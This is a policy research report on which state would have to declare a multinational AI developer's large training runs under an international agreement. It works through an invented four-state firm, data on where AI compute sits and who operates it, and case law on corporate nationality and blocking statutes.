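# Which state declares a multinational AI developer's training runs under an international agreement

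## Why it can be unclear which state must declare a training run

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Some proposed international agreements on AI would oblige governments to declare large runs. A declaration is a statement of facts about an activity or site that a party must make to a treaty body or the other parties. The answering state is the state that must make the declaration or ensure that someone makes it correctly. The answering state is clear if a firm's head office, researchers and computers are all in one country, but if they are spread across several, an agreement without a rule for identifying it can end up with more than one answering state or none.

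It can be unclear which state must declare a training run because parts of the run can be in different countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites two precedents for declarations in arms control. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave each other inventories of their large warships, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities. The state responsible for declaring a warship or a chemical plant is rarely in doubt, because a warship belongs to a navy and a plant stands on a state's territory.

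Treaties normally put the duty on states because states sign them and can make firms comply through legislation, licences, fines and police. For example, after the United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations for American companies. This arrangement works only if it is clear which state's legislation should apply to the firm.

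*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could report before a large run, including start and end dates, expected FLOP, a description of the training data, the expected level of capability, and the location and ownership of the computers. These entries are useful partly because a government can compare them. Duration, computation, data and capability should be roughly in proportion, so a government that has all four figures can notice when one doesn't fit. If it has figures for only part of the run, the comparison would be misleading.

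The political texts of 2026 create no duty to declare training runs. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories accept that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development" and promise to share information, but none of them has to declare a run. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration, but the United States, where all three have their headquarters, did not. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to share sensitive details with "their respective home governments", without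 defining a home government.

The 2025 draft treaty goes further. Under its Article IV each party must report any run above 10²² FLOP before the run starts, whether the party itself or "any entity within its jurisdiction" conducts it. The drafters give no rule for an entity that is within several jurisdictions at once. (Older arms-control treaties often use the wider phrase "jurisdiction or control", which also takes in places that a state holds in fact.)

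### Firm X

An invented case makes the difficulty easier to see. Firm X carries out one training run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement requires a declaration for any run above 2×10²⁶ FLOP. The firm's parts lie in four states:

| State | What Firm X has there | Party to the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The parent company | Yes |
| B | A subsidiary that employs the researchers and launches the run | Yes |
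| C | Computers that perform 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP of the run | Yes |
| D | Computers that perform 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP of the run | No |

A training run of this size is realistic. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025, and its researchers extrapolate that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

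Splitting a run between sites is also established practice, at least within one country. Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data. The sites then combine their results, and every copy receives the same update. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training when the sites are physically distant and one entity coordinates them, and gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an NVIDIA test on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart, far enough to cross a border in much of Europe. Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes this bandwidth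 as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centres.

There is less evidence that large training runs cross borders. The developers of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 have not published the distances between their sites. One run did use computers in the United States, Europe and Asia, but its model had only 10 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Some people want to do this at full scale. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) argues that European countries could combine data centres that are individually too small for frontier work, partly because no single site can get enough power. Such a run would look much like Firm X's, with C and D as neighbouring states.

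### The facts that can tie a run to a state

Lawyers need a connecting factor, which is a fact that ties a firm or an activity to a state. At least six facts could serve as the connecting factor for a training run.

The obvious basis for jurisdiction is the location of the computers, which points to C and D. A state has authority over what happens on its territory, and a data centre is hard to move or hide. But a territorial claim can depend on more than where the machines are. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, gives the example of a fraud begun in one country and completed in another, where both countries may claim territorial jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, B could claim that the run takes place partly in B, since people there start and steer it.

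Three more factors concern the company. One is the place of incorporation of the company that runs the job, which for Firm X is B. Another is the seat of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group that no other company controls, and that leads to A. The third is ownership. It leads first to A, because the parent owns the subsidiary, but anyone who keeps following it arrives at the parent's own shareholders, who may live anywhere. National traditions differ on these factors. Oxman notes that many common-law countries go by incorporation and many civil-law countries by the company's seat, while some states claim companies that their nationals control, at least for some purposes. (Shareholders' nationality did not help Belgium in the *Barcelona Traction* case before the International Court of Justice.)

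The research staff are in B, which suggests that B should declare the run. They know what the run is for and what data goes into it, so they are the best source for much of Belfield's list. But they are also the easiest part of the firm to move, and a remote team may be spread across several states.

The last possible basis is the nationality of the operator, the company that runs a data centre or sells its computing capacity. The operator's only connection to the AI developer may be a rental contract. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks" because a government can reach a data centre abroad by regulating an operator headquartered at home. If Firm X rents its computers from a company in a fifth state, that state also has a claim. This could be useful in D, which has made no commitments, because the operator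 of the data centre there might come from a state that has made them.

Several of these answers depend on the firm's legal structure. A branch is an office or site abroad that is legally part of the parent company. A subsidiary is a separate company, often incorporated abroad, that the parent owns or controls. Suppose Firm X turned its subsidiary in B into a branch. The same staff would start the same run, but the parent would now be the company launching it, so a rule based on incorporation would require the parent's state of incorporation to declare it instead of B. A's position is weaker when the firm uses a subsidiary. Oxman records that European and Latin American governments protested when the United States tried to control American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and that some states passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with the enforcement of foreign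 laws. If A ordered the subsidiary to hand over its training records, B could in principle forbid it to obey.

A connecting factor also does not give a state every kind of power. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for a person or activity. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, which normally stops at the border unless another state consents. The classic source is the 1927 *Lotus* case between France and Turkey. Ryngaert explains in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (2015) that a state may not enforce its laws abroad without a permissive rule from custom or treaty, even where it may lawfully apply those laws to events abroad. So A can order the parent to report and B can order the subsidiary to do so, but only C and D can send an inspector to the machines on their own authority.

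Ryngaert considers it not fully settled whether the ban on enforcement abroad also stops a state from searching foreign computers over a network. He cites a Belgian provision that lets an investigating judge order data to be copied from abroad, provided that the authorities inform the state concerned. He thinks such searches are hard to reconcile with *Lotus*.

Several states can have jurisdiction to prescribe rules for the same training run, and Ryngaert finds no rule that gives priority to the state with the greatest interest. States long ago removed much of this uncertainty for ships by giving each ship the nationality of the state that registers it, and Oxman notes that a ship sailing the high seas under two flags counts as having no nationality. Training runs have no such registration, so the negotiators of an agreement would have to choose which link to a state determines who declares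 a run, or rank several links.

### What three simple rules would do

The first possible rule is that each state counts only the computing on its own territory. C counts 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the threshold of 2×10²⁶, so it has nothing to declare. The 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP in D is also below the threshold, and D is not a party to the agreement anyway. No computing takes place in A or B. This rule leaves a gap, because no state declares the run even though its total computing is 50% above the threshold.

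The gap widens with the number of states. If a firm divides a run equally among *n* states and the threshold in each is *T*, no state has to declare until the whole run exceeds *n* × *T*. With a threshold of 2×10²⁶, a run split between two states can reach 4×10²⁶ without being declared, and a run split among three can reach 6×10²⁶, which is more than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Firm X may have split its run for innocent reasons such as electricity supply. But Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could also divide a run among cloud providers to stay under a threshold, which they call compute structuring. Counting compute by territory would let developers do the same by dividing a run among states.

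A much lower threshold, such as the draft treaty's 10²² FLOP, would help because C's share alone would far exceed it. But C would then declare 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP, and a reader of that declaration would think the model was smaller than it is. D's share would still be missing. The 2025 text deals with states like D separately, by denying non-parties chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

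Now suppose that any link is enough and that each state with a link declares the whole run. A declares 3×10²⁶ FLOP because the parent is there, B because the subsidiary is there, and C because some of the computers are. A registry that adds up the declarations records 9×10²⁶ FLOP, three times the true figure. This double counting is probably the easiest failure to repair, since the firm could give the run a number and all three states could quote it. But the repair depends on the declarations matching. A will have its figures from the parent, B from the researchers and C perhaps from the data centre, and if the totals or dates differ, the registry has to work out whether they describe the same run. When states share a duty, each may also be tempted to assume that another has already filed, and if all three do so, the run again goes undeclared.

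Under the remaining rule, only the company that launched the run counts. B then makes a single declaration of 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which avoids both a gap and a double count. On paper this is the best of the three results, but it creates a third failure: B may be unable to check what it declares, because it may have no access to the computers. B can question the researchers, demand the subsidiary's records and punish a false statement, but it cannot enter the data centres in C or D to see whether the records are true.

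An agreement could solve the part of this problem that involves C, because C is a party and could consent in advance to inspections or promise to confirm B's figures. D has consented to nothing, so for 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, two-fifths of the run, B would depend on what the firm or the operator chose to show it. Making A declare the run instead would not help, since A has neither the computers nor the researchers and would have to get its information from the parent, which would get it from B.

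## Where AI firms have their legal seats, staff and data centres

Firm X is spread across four states, but the largest American developers are more concentrated. Their parent companies are headquartered in the United States, and the five most powerful AI data centres that Epoch AI lists are there too. Most of the connecting factors connect these firms to one government. The factors more often connect a firm to different governments when its computers are abroad, where one company may run the building, another own the chips and a third rent them. Public data usually show where the computers are, but often not who is using them.

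### Where the computers are

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025 and China 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Each system could support large-scale AI training, stood on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity, and does so unevenly, with about half of Meta's computers and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still trust the country shares because they could check them against other data.

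Customs records give a similar split. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and production data to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound. Customs records can also miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at about a third of China's capacity.

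That leaves nearly a fifth of the world's capacity in other countries. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, those 132 regions are in 33 countries, 24 of which have infrastructure for training. Any of the 24 could be C or D in the Firm X case.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

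Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a data centre has a foreign operator. In mid-2024 they used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, asking the same question about each, and checked by hand everything they recorded. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined investment of $360 billion. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024.

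They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, and assigned it to the country of its headquarters. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a substitute. Their results were:

| Operator's headquarters | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
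|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same country as the data centre | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these are larger ones and account for nearly half of the investment. The second figure is quite uncertain because some of the investment has no identified operator. The American share would be 48% if American companies operated none of that investment and 84% if they operated all of it. Where the operator is known, the American share is about 75%.

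Richardson and colleagues estimate that about 53% of investment is under foreign operators. That figure seems to include Chinese companies' data centres inside China, and without those it would be nearer 49%. The sample may also lean towards projects that governments had promoted, because the standard question was whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects". A search for ordinary commercial data centres might have found more foreign operators.

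The result also depends on which role a company must play to count as a connection. American companies operate projects that account for 56% of the AI investment in the dataset, and they are involved as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier in 93% of it. An agreement that accepted any commercial link as a connecting factor would therefore connect the United States to almost every large AI project in the sample, while one limited to operators would connect it to little more than half, measured by investment.

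Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority, through territory or operators, over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start from an outside estimate that 54% is on American soil, then add 48% of the remaining 46% to account for American operators abroad. For AI data centres they use 56% instead of 48% and get 80%. The 54% isn't specific to AI, though. Replacing it with Epoch AI's 72% would raise the AI figure to about 88%, or 82% if American companies operate nothing in China. All of these figures describe possible legal claims, which Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with the host countries.

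### Why the operator is often not the developer

The operator's nationality shows which government might be able to demand records from the data centre, but not whose training run is on the machines. If a Chinese company rents computers in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, the study counts the project as American-operated.

AI developers often rent computing capacity from specialist companies, because AI data centres are expensive to build and cheaper per chip at large scale, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not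 counting smuggled chips or capacity that they rent abroad.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, owned very little of the hardware they were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using chips with the combined performance of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic has signed since then. A developer with its own data centres may also share them with competitors. For example, SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

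Oracle owns the computers at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon owns those at Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The owner, user and location of each site all point to the United States, so it hardly matters which of them determines the declaring state. The choice is harder for a project near Narvik, Norway. Under the plan as first announced, OpenAI would use a data centre there owned equally by Nscale, a British data-centre company, and Aker, a Norwegian firm. Baxtel's *OpenAI* lists the project's target as 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. If OpenAI trained a model there, the computers would be in Norway, the developer would be American, and Britain would have a claim through Nscale.

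Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has the clearest case of a large site whose user isn't publicly known. Training doesn't need to be near customers, because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, which Fortune (2025) gives as a reason American and Chinese demand has spread so far from home. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025) lists Microsoft, Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among the companies with data centres or investments there. The largest Johor campus in Epoch AI's data belongs to DayOne, a data-centre company headquartered in Singapore, as TechNode Global reports. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus has 584,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters as many as Microsoft's site in Atlanta, but the owner of the chips is unknown.

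A site of this size could handle a frontier training run on its own. If its chips ran at a third of their theoretical peak speed, they would finish Firm X's 3×10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days. Malaysia would have to declare the run under a rule based on location, and Singapore might have to under a rule based on the operator. Applying a rule based on the developer would first require finding out who had rented the machines.

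The Johor campus also shows how quickly Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects has become dated. The campus had about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, just after the study's data end, and has grown seventeenfold since. Its estimated cost of $17.9 billion equals 5% of all the investment the study recorded worldwide.

### Four developers compared

The places where developers have their companies, researchers and computers differ more than the national totals suggest:

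| Developer | Parent's place of incorporation | Head office and other research offices | Example of a large computing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware, United States | San Francisco; London, Zurich | New Carlisle, Indiana (owned by Amazon) |
| Google DeepMind | Delaware, United States (Alphabet) | London; Mountain View, California | Omaha, Nebraska (owned by Google) |
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands | Beijing; Singapore, United States | Johor, Malaysia |
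| Mistral AI | France | Paris; London, Palo Alto | Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris |

Anthropic is the easiest of the four to place. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public, gives Delaware as the state of incorporation and San Francisco as the principal office. Incorporation, seat and the large site in Indiana all make the United States the answering state. Only a rule based on research staff could give another answer, and then only if the staff in London or Zurich had launched the run. (The San Francisco address on the filing is a private mailbox, so a rule based on the company's seat would need a better test than its official address.)

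Google DeepMind looks more like Firm X. It began as an independent British company, which Google bought in 2014. Its head office is still in London, but its parent and much of the computing are in the United States. Britain has a good claim to declare the training runs for some of Google's most important models if the duty falls on the state where staff start and steer the run, but no claim if it falls on the state where the parent or the computers are located.

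ByteDance's head office, place of incorporation and data centres could each point to a different state. Its head office is in Beijing, but its ultimate parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory whose foreign relations the United Kingdom conducts. A rule based on the ultimate parent's place of incorporation could therefore make the United Kingdom responsible for declaring the training runs of a company run from Beijing. Negotiators seem unlikely to accept that result, which is a strong reason not to rely on incorporation alone. A rule based on the head office would make China responsible, though governments have already disagreed about the nationality of some AI firms that moved their head offices. If ByteDance trained a model in Johor, a rule based on the location of the computers would point to Malaysia.

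Mistral, the European developer, is currently as easy to assign to one state as Anthropic. It is incorporated in France and has its head office and main computing site there. That may change, because it has also announced a data centre in Sweden. A European developer that needs more electricity than is available in its home country can quite easily end up with its parent company in one EU country and its computers in another.

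Four firms are too few to show how often the factors conflict. They do suggest that most Western developers are incorporated and headquartered in the same state, and that conflicts come mainly from foreign research offices and rented computers. Chinese firms with offshore parents are an exception, and an agreement couldn't treat this exception as minor because these firms are among the strongest developers outside the United States.

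### Training runs spread over several countries

The runs discussed so far each take place in one country, even if the company belongs to another. Firm X's run is split between two countries, and the documented cases of such runs are small.

The best-known example is the 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024. Because internet connections were slow, each group of computers worked alone for about 100 steps before exchanging a compressed update with the others, which cut traffic several hundredfold. The model learned from about 1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The run took about 6×10²² FLOP, based on the common rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

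That is about 8,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that appeared in 2026, narrowed the gap. It learned from a similar amount of text, so by the same rule of thumb it took almost 5×10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Its organisers let anyone with suitable hardware take part over the internet. Even the organisers of such a run may find it hard to say which countries the computers were in.

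Both runs would be far below the 2×10²⁶ FLOP limit in Firm X's agreement, but the 2025 draft treaty's reporting duty would apply to them because they are above its threshold of 10²² FLOP. From its first day, the treaty would need a rule for runs that cross borders, because the threshold is so low.

There is no public evidence that any frontier run has been split between data centres in different countries. Pilz and colleagues expect more developers to split runs between sites, mainly for lack of electricity. If the trends they measured continue, the leading supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. A developer that can't get that much power in one place might look for the rest in another country.

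Renting one large site abroad is simpler, however, than splitting a run across borders. The Johor campus could do Firm X's whole run without any slow links between countries. For large runs, then, negotiators are likely to first encounter a developer from one state training entirely in another. Firm X's arrangement probably isn't how most foreign training happens today, but a rule that works for it should also work for the simpler case.

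### What public data cannot show

Researchers can estimate a data centre's computing capacity from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images. They estimate the site's power from the type and number of cooling units, then work out how many chips that power could supply. They check these estimates against permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States.

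Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre can fail to show which company uses it and how much of it, because rental arrangements are often secret. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a model or running a chatbot for users.

The legal entity is even harder to identify. Developers normally announce models under the group's name, so outsiders don't learn which company in the group signed the contract for the computers, which employed the researchers and which launched the training run. For Firm X, these facts determine whether A or B must make the declaration under a rule based on the company that launched the run. Securities filings help a little, since American rules require a listed company to name its significant subsidiaries, but not to say which of them train models. Many developers are privately held and file much less.

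Heim and colleagues point out that computing providers have customers' billing information and basic technical data on how the hardware is used. They think providers could probably tell from this whether a job is a large training run and how much computing it has consumed. Providers can't at present confirm what data went into the model unless they have access to the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore confirm the FLOP figure in a declaration and give the name on the contract, though that name may belong to a subsidiary that only buys computing. If the company launching the run determines which state declares it, the agreement would have to require the firm to name that company and give some authority the right to check the statement against the provider's records.

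## Court rulings on the nationality of companies and their subsidiaries

Once Firm X has named the company that launched its training run, an agreement still has to assign that company to a state. Courts have usually chosen the state where the company is incorporated, even when foreigners own all of it. But they developed this rule in disputes about compensation and trade embargoes, and it only partly suits a duty to report training runs.

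### The Barcelona Traction case

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company founded in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia. It had Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries, and Belgium maintained that Belgians held 88% of its shares. After the Spanish Civil War, Spain refused to release the foreign currency that the company needed to pay its sterling bonds. In 1948 three Spanish bondholders asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, which it did within three days. The trustees in bankruptcy later cancelled the subsidiaries' shares, which were outside Spain, issued new ones and auctioned them to a new Spanish company.

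Canada protested on Barcelona Traction's behalf for several years and then stopped. Belgium sued Spain in 1962 for the damage to the company's Belgian shareholders, and the Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that only the company's national state could make a claim, and that this state was Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office (its official address). The judges acknowledged that some governments also consider where a company is managed or who owns its shares, but they found that no absolute test of a "genuine connection" was generally accepted. They also noted that Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts in Canada, held board meetings there for many years and remained under Canadian law for over 50 years. It is therefore less certain how they would have ruled on a company whose only link to Canada was its registration.

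The Court's main practical objection to relying on ownership was that shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so several governments could bring competing claims. This is also a good reason not to use ownership to decide which state declares a training run, since the state responsible for declaring a listed developer's runs could change within a week through share trading.

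The judgment leaves room for exceptions. National courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners, for example in cases of fraud or "to prevent the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". The Court thought that this process could play a similar role in international law. It could help against a developer that put a subsidiary in a non-party state purely to avoid declaring its runs. But the Court described the process as exceptional and did not apply it in Belgium's case. If Firm X has its researchers in B simply because good engineers live there, there is no abuse to correct.

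### A right to claim is not a duty to report

*Barcelona Traction* was about diplomatic protection. Article 1 of the *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* defines this as a state holding another state responsible for a wrongful injury to one of its own nationals. A state can choose whether to make such a claim. The Court held that Canada was free to stop helping the company at any time, and that Belgium could not bring a claim in its place, because Canada kept its right to claim even when it wasn't using it.

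That reasoning would work badly for declarations, because if B failed to declare Firm X's run, no other state could declare it. A reporting duty needs a back-up state, and the Court's reasons for refusing one have less force here. The Court worried, for example, that Spain might agree on compensation with Canada and then face a second claim from Belgium over the same events. A second declaration of the same run would only give the registry some extra checking.

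The American lawyer Andreas Lowenfeld draws a similar distinction in his report for the Institute of International Law's *Session de Milan* (1993). In *Barcelona Traction*, Belgium was acting on behalf of parent companies, whereas regulators usually want to know whether a parent is responsible for its subsidiary. Lowenfeld adds that the Court has not always followed that ruling. In the *Elsi* case of 1989, it let the United States bring a claim over an American company's Italian subsidiary, although the claim failed on other grounds.

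Without a treaty commitment, a state is not responsible for what private companies do unless it later endorses their acts, as Dahlitz explains in *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation*. B therefore has no duty to declare the run merely because it registered the subsidiary. The agreement has to create that duty, and the negotiators can assign it to A, B or both. They can start from the familiar rule in *Barcelona Traction*, but they aren't bound by it.

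### The exception for companies run from elsewhere

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, dealt with companies that have weak links to their state of incorporation in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. Article 9 keeps incorporation as the normal test. Another state replaces the state of incorporation only if:

- foreign nationals control the company;
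- the company has no substantial business activities where it is incorporated; and
- its management and its financial control are both in that other state.

If a company's managers are in one state and its financial control is in another, the state of incorporation remains its state of nationality. The Commission's commentary, a United Nations document, says that a registered office may be a "mere sham" and that a state with only a tenuous link to a company will rarely protect it.

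This exception could help with ByteDance, whose Cayman Islands parent would otherwise make the United Kingdom the answering state. China could replace the United Kingdom as the parent's national state if the parent did no substantial business in the islands and both its management and its financial control were in China. If investors elsewhere held financial control, the United Kingdom would remain the parent's national state.

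Under Article 9, B remains the national state of Firm X's subsidiary even though the parent in A controls it, because the subsidiary employs the researchers in B, which is surely a substantial activity. The article changes the nationality of shell companies rather than working subsidiaries, and a developer might avoid that change by moving a modest team to the state of incorporation. Neither the article nor its commentary defines "substantial".

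Even the ordinary test can point to two states. A United Nations record of the Commission's debate includes the objection that companies are quite often formed in one state and have their registered office in another. The articles are also only a draft, and *The Relevance of the 2006 Draft Articles* (2026) notes that tribunals hearing disputes between investors and states have not explicitly applied them. An AI agreement could borrow the exception, but its own text would have to include it.

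### American orders to foreign subsidiaries

The United States has often tried to control companies abroad through their American owners. Its embargo rules for China, for instance, covered any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was organised. Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how such an order failed in France in the 1960s. The American government told Fruehauf, an American company, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying truck trailers for China, and threatened both companies with penalties. Three French directors of the subsidiary went to court, and the court put an administrator in temporary control of the subsidiary so that it could carry out the contract. The order to Fruehauf was useless once Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary, and the American government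 dropped the matter.

A much larger dispute began after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The United States blamed the Soviet Union and restricted American exports for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments did not challenge the legality of these restrictions. But in June 1982, President Reagan extended them to equipment that American-owned companies made abroad and to equipment that unrelated foreign companies made under American licences.

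The European Community protested that the new measures violated international law. It cited *Barcelona Traction* to show that a subsidiary incorporated in Europe was not American. According to Lowenfeld, the Community admitted that the case was about diplomatic protection but argued that it reflected a general principle. Britain ordered four companies to deliver their turbines to the Soviet Union. France ordered Dresser France, the wholly owned subsidiary of an American company, to complete its contracts or face criminal penalties. The American government responded by barring companies that had broken the embargo from trading in American exports. It gave up the extended ban in November, when the quarrel with its allies had become too damaging.

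A Dutch court has ruled that an American company's subsidiary was Dutch. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, from the Dutch company Sensor for the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because its parent was American. In September 1982 the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to perform the contract, holding that it was Dutch because it was organised under Dutch law and had both its registered office and its "real centre of administration" in the Netherlands. The law report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists other possible grounds for American jurisdiction that the case raised, including the protection of national interests and effects within the United States.

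*Sensor* is useful evidence, but it is only one district court's ruling, and the company was registered and actually managed in the same country, so the court didn't have to choose between the two criteria. Governments' reactions are probably stronger evidence. Gestri, writing about a draft chemical weapons treaty that had no rule for companies' activities abroad, finds that several states, including American allies, consistently opposed the American claims. Sweden, however, made a similar claim when it applied its 1979 ban on investment in South Africa to the foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies.

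### Parent and subsidiary as one economic unit

European competition law pays much less attention to the legal separation between companies in a group. The European Commission and the Court of Justice applied the Community's rules to parent companies outside it in cases involving the British firm ICI in 1972, the year before Britain joined, and the American firm Commercial Solvents in 1974. As Gestri explains, they reasoned that a foreign parent and the European subsidiary it controls form a single economic unit.

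A parent can control a subsidiary without owning a majority of its shares. Lowenfeld gives the example of a parent that has 30% of the votes and appoints most of the directors, where nobody else has a comparable holding. Control depends on whether the subsidiary's principal decisions need the parent's direction or approval. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to have decisive influence over its conduct unless the parent proves otherwise.

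The Community treated corporate groups as single units in 1972 and insisted on their separateness in 1982. These positions seem contradictory, but the cases involved different uses of authority. In the competition cases, European authorities reached a foreign parent through its European subsidiary because of conduct that affected their own market. In the pipeline dispute, the United States used its authority over parent companies to control what their subsidiaries did in Europe, against the wishes of the governments there.

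The competition cases therefore help B more than A. B could argue that Firm X's parent and subsidiary form one unit and require the parent to supply any figures missing from the subsidiary's records, although B would need A's help if the parent refused. The cases don't make the subsidiary a national of A. Other fields have no agreed rule for corporate groups either. The Institute of International Law's *Obligations of Multinational Enterprises and their Member Companies* (1995) describes states' laws on jurisdiction over such groups as "different and sometimes inconsistent".

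### What A may order and what B may block

An order to report is much less intrusive than an embargo. Lowenfeld distinguishes rules that merely burden a corporate group, such as uniform accounting, from orders that directly conflict with the law of the subsidiary's state. He thinks the pipeline conflict would not have arisen if the United States had required Dresser France only to report. By the same reasoning, state A may require Firm X's parent to get the run's dates, location and total FLOP from the subsidiary and declare them.

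Reporting can still cause a conflict when the subsidiary's state considers the information secret. During the United Nations sanctions against Rhodesia, oil reached the country through South Africa, where Mobil and other international companies had subsidiaries. Mobil told a congressional hearing in 1976 that it could not find out what its South African affiliates had known. South African law made it a crime to send information abroad if doing so would harm the country's security. A government could argue today that disclosing training data or methods would harm its security, though this would be less convincing for a run's start date.

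Several current laws would let B block disclosure. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 in the pipeline dispute, and the Act also lets a minister forbid companies to give commercial information to foreign authorities in some circumstances. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Firm X's subsidiary were Chinese, A might therefore be unable to get the subsidiary's training records through an investigation.

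The European Union's Blocking Regulation is narrower. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, so it could block an AI reporting law only if the Union added that law to the list. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) describes how the Union expanded the regulation to cover the sanctions on Iran that President Trump had restored. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if no American authority has specifically ordered a company to follow the sanctions.

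For Firm X, the precedents and blocking laws suggest the following results:

| Order from A | A's legal position | What B could do |
|---|---|---|
| The parent declares what it already knows | Strong, because the parent is A's national | Very little |
| The parent collects the subsidiary's records and files them | Fairly strong | Forbid the subsidiary to send them |
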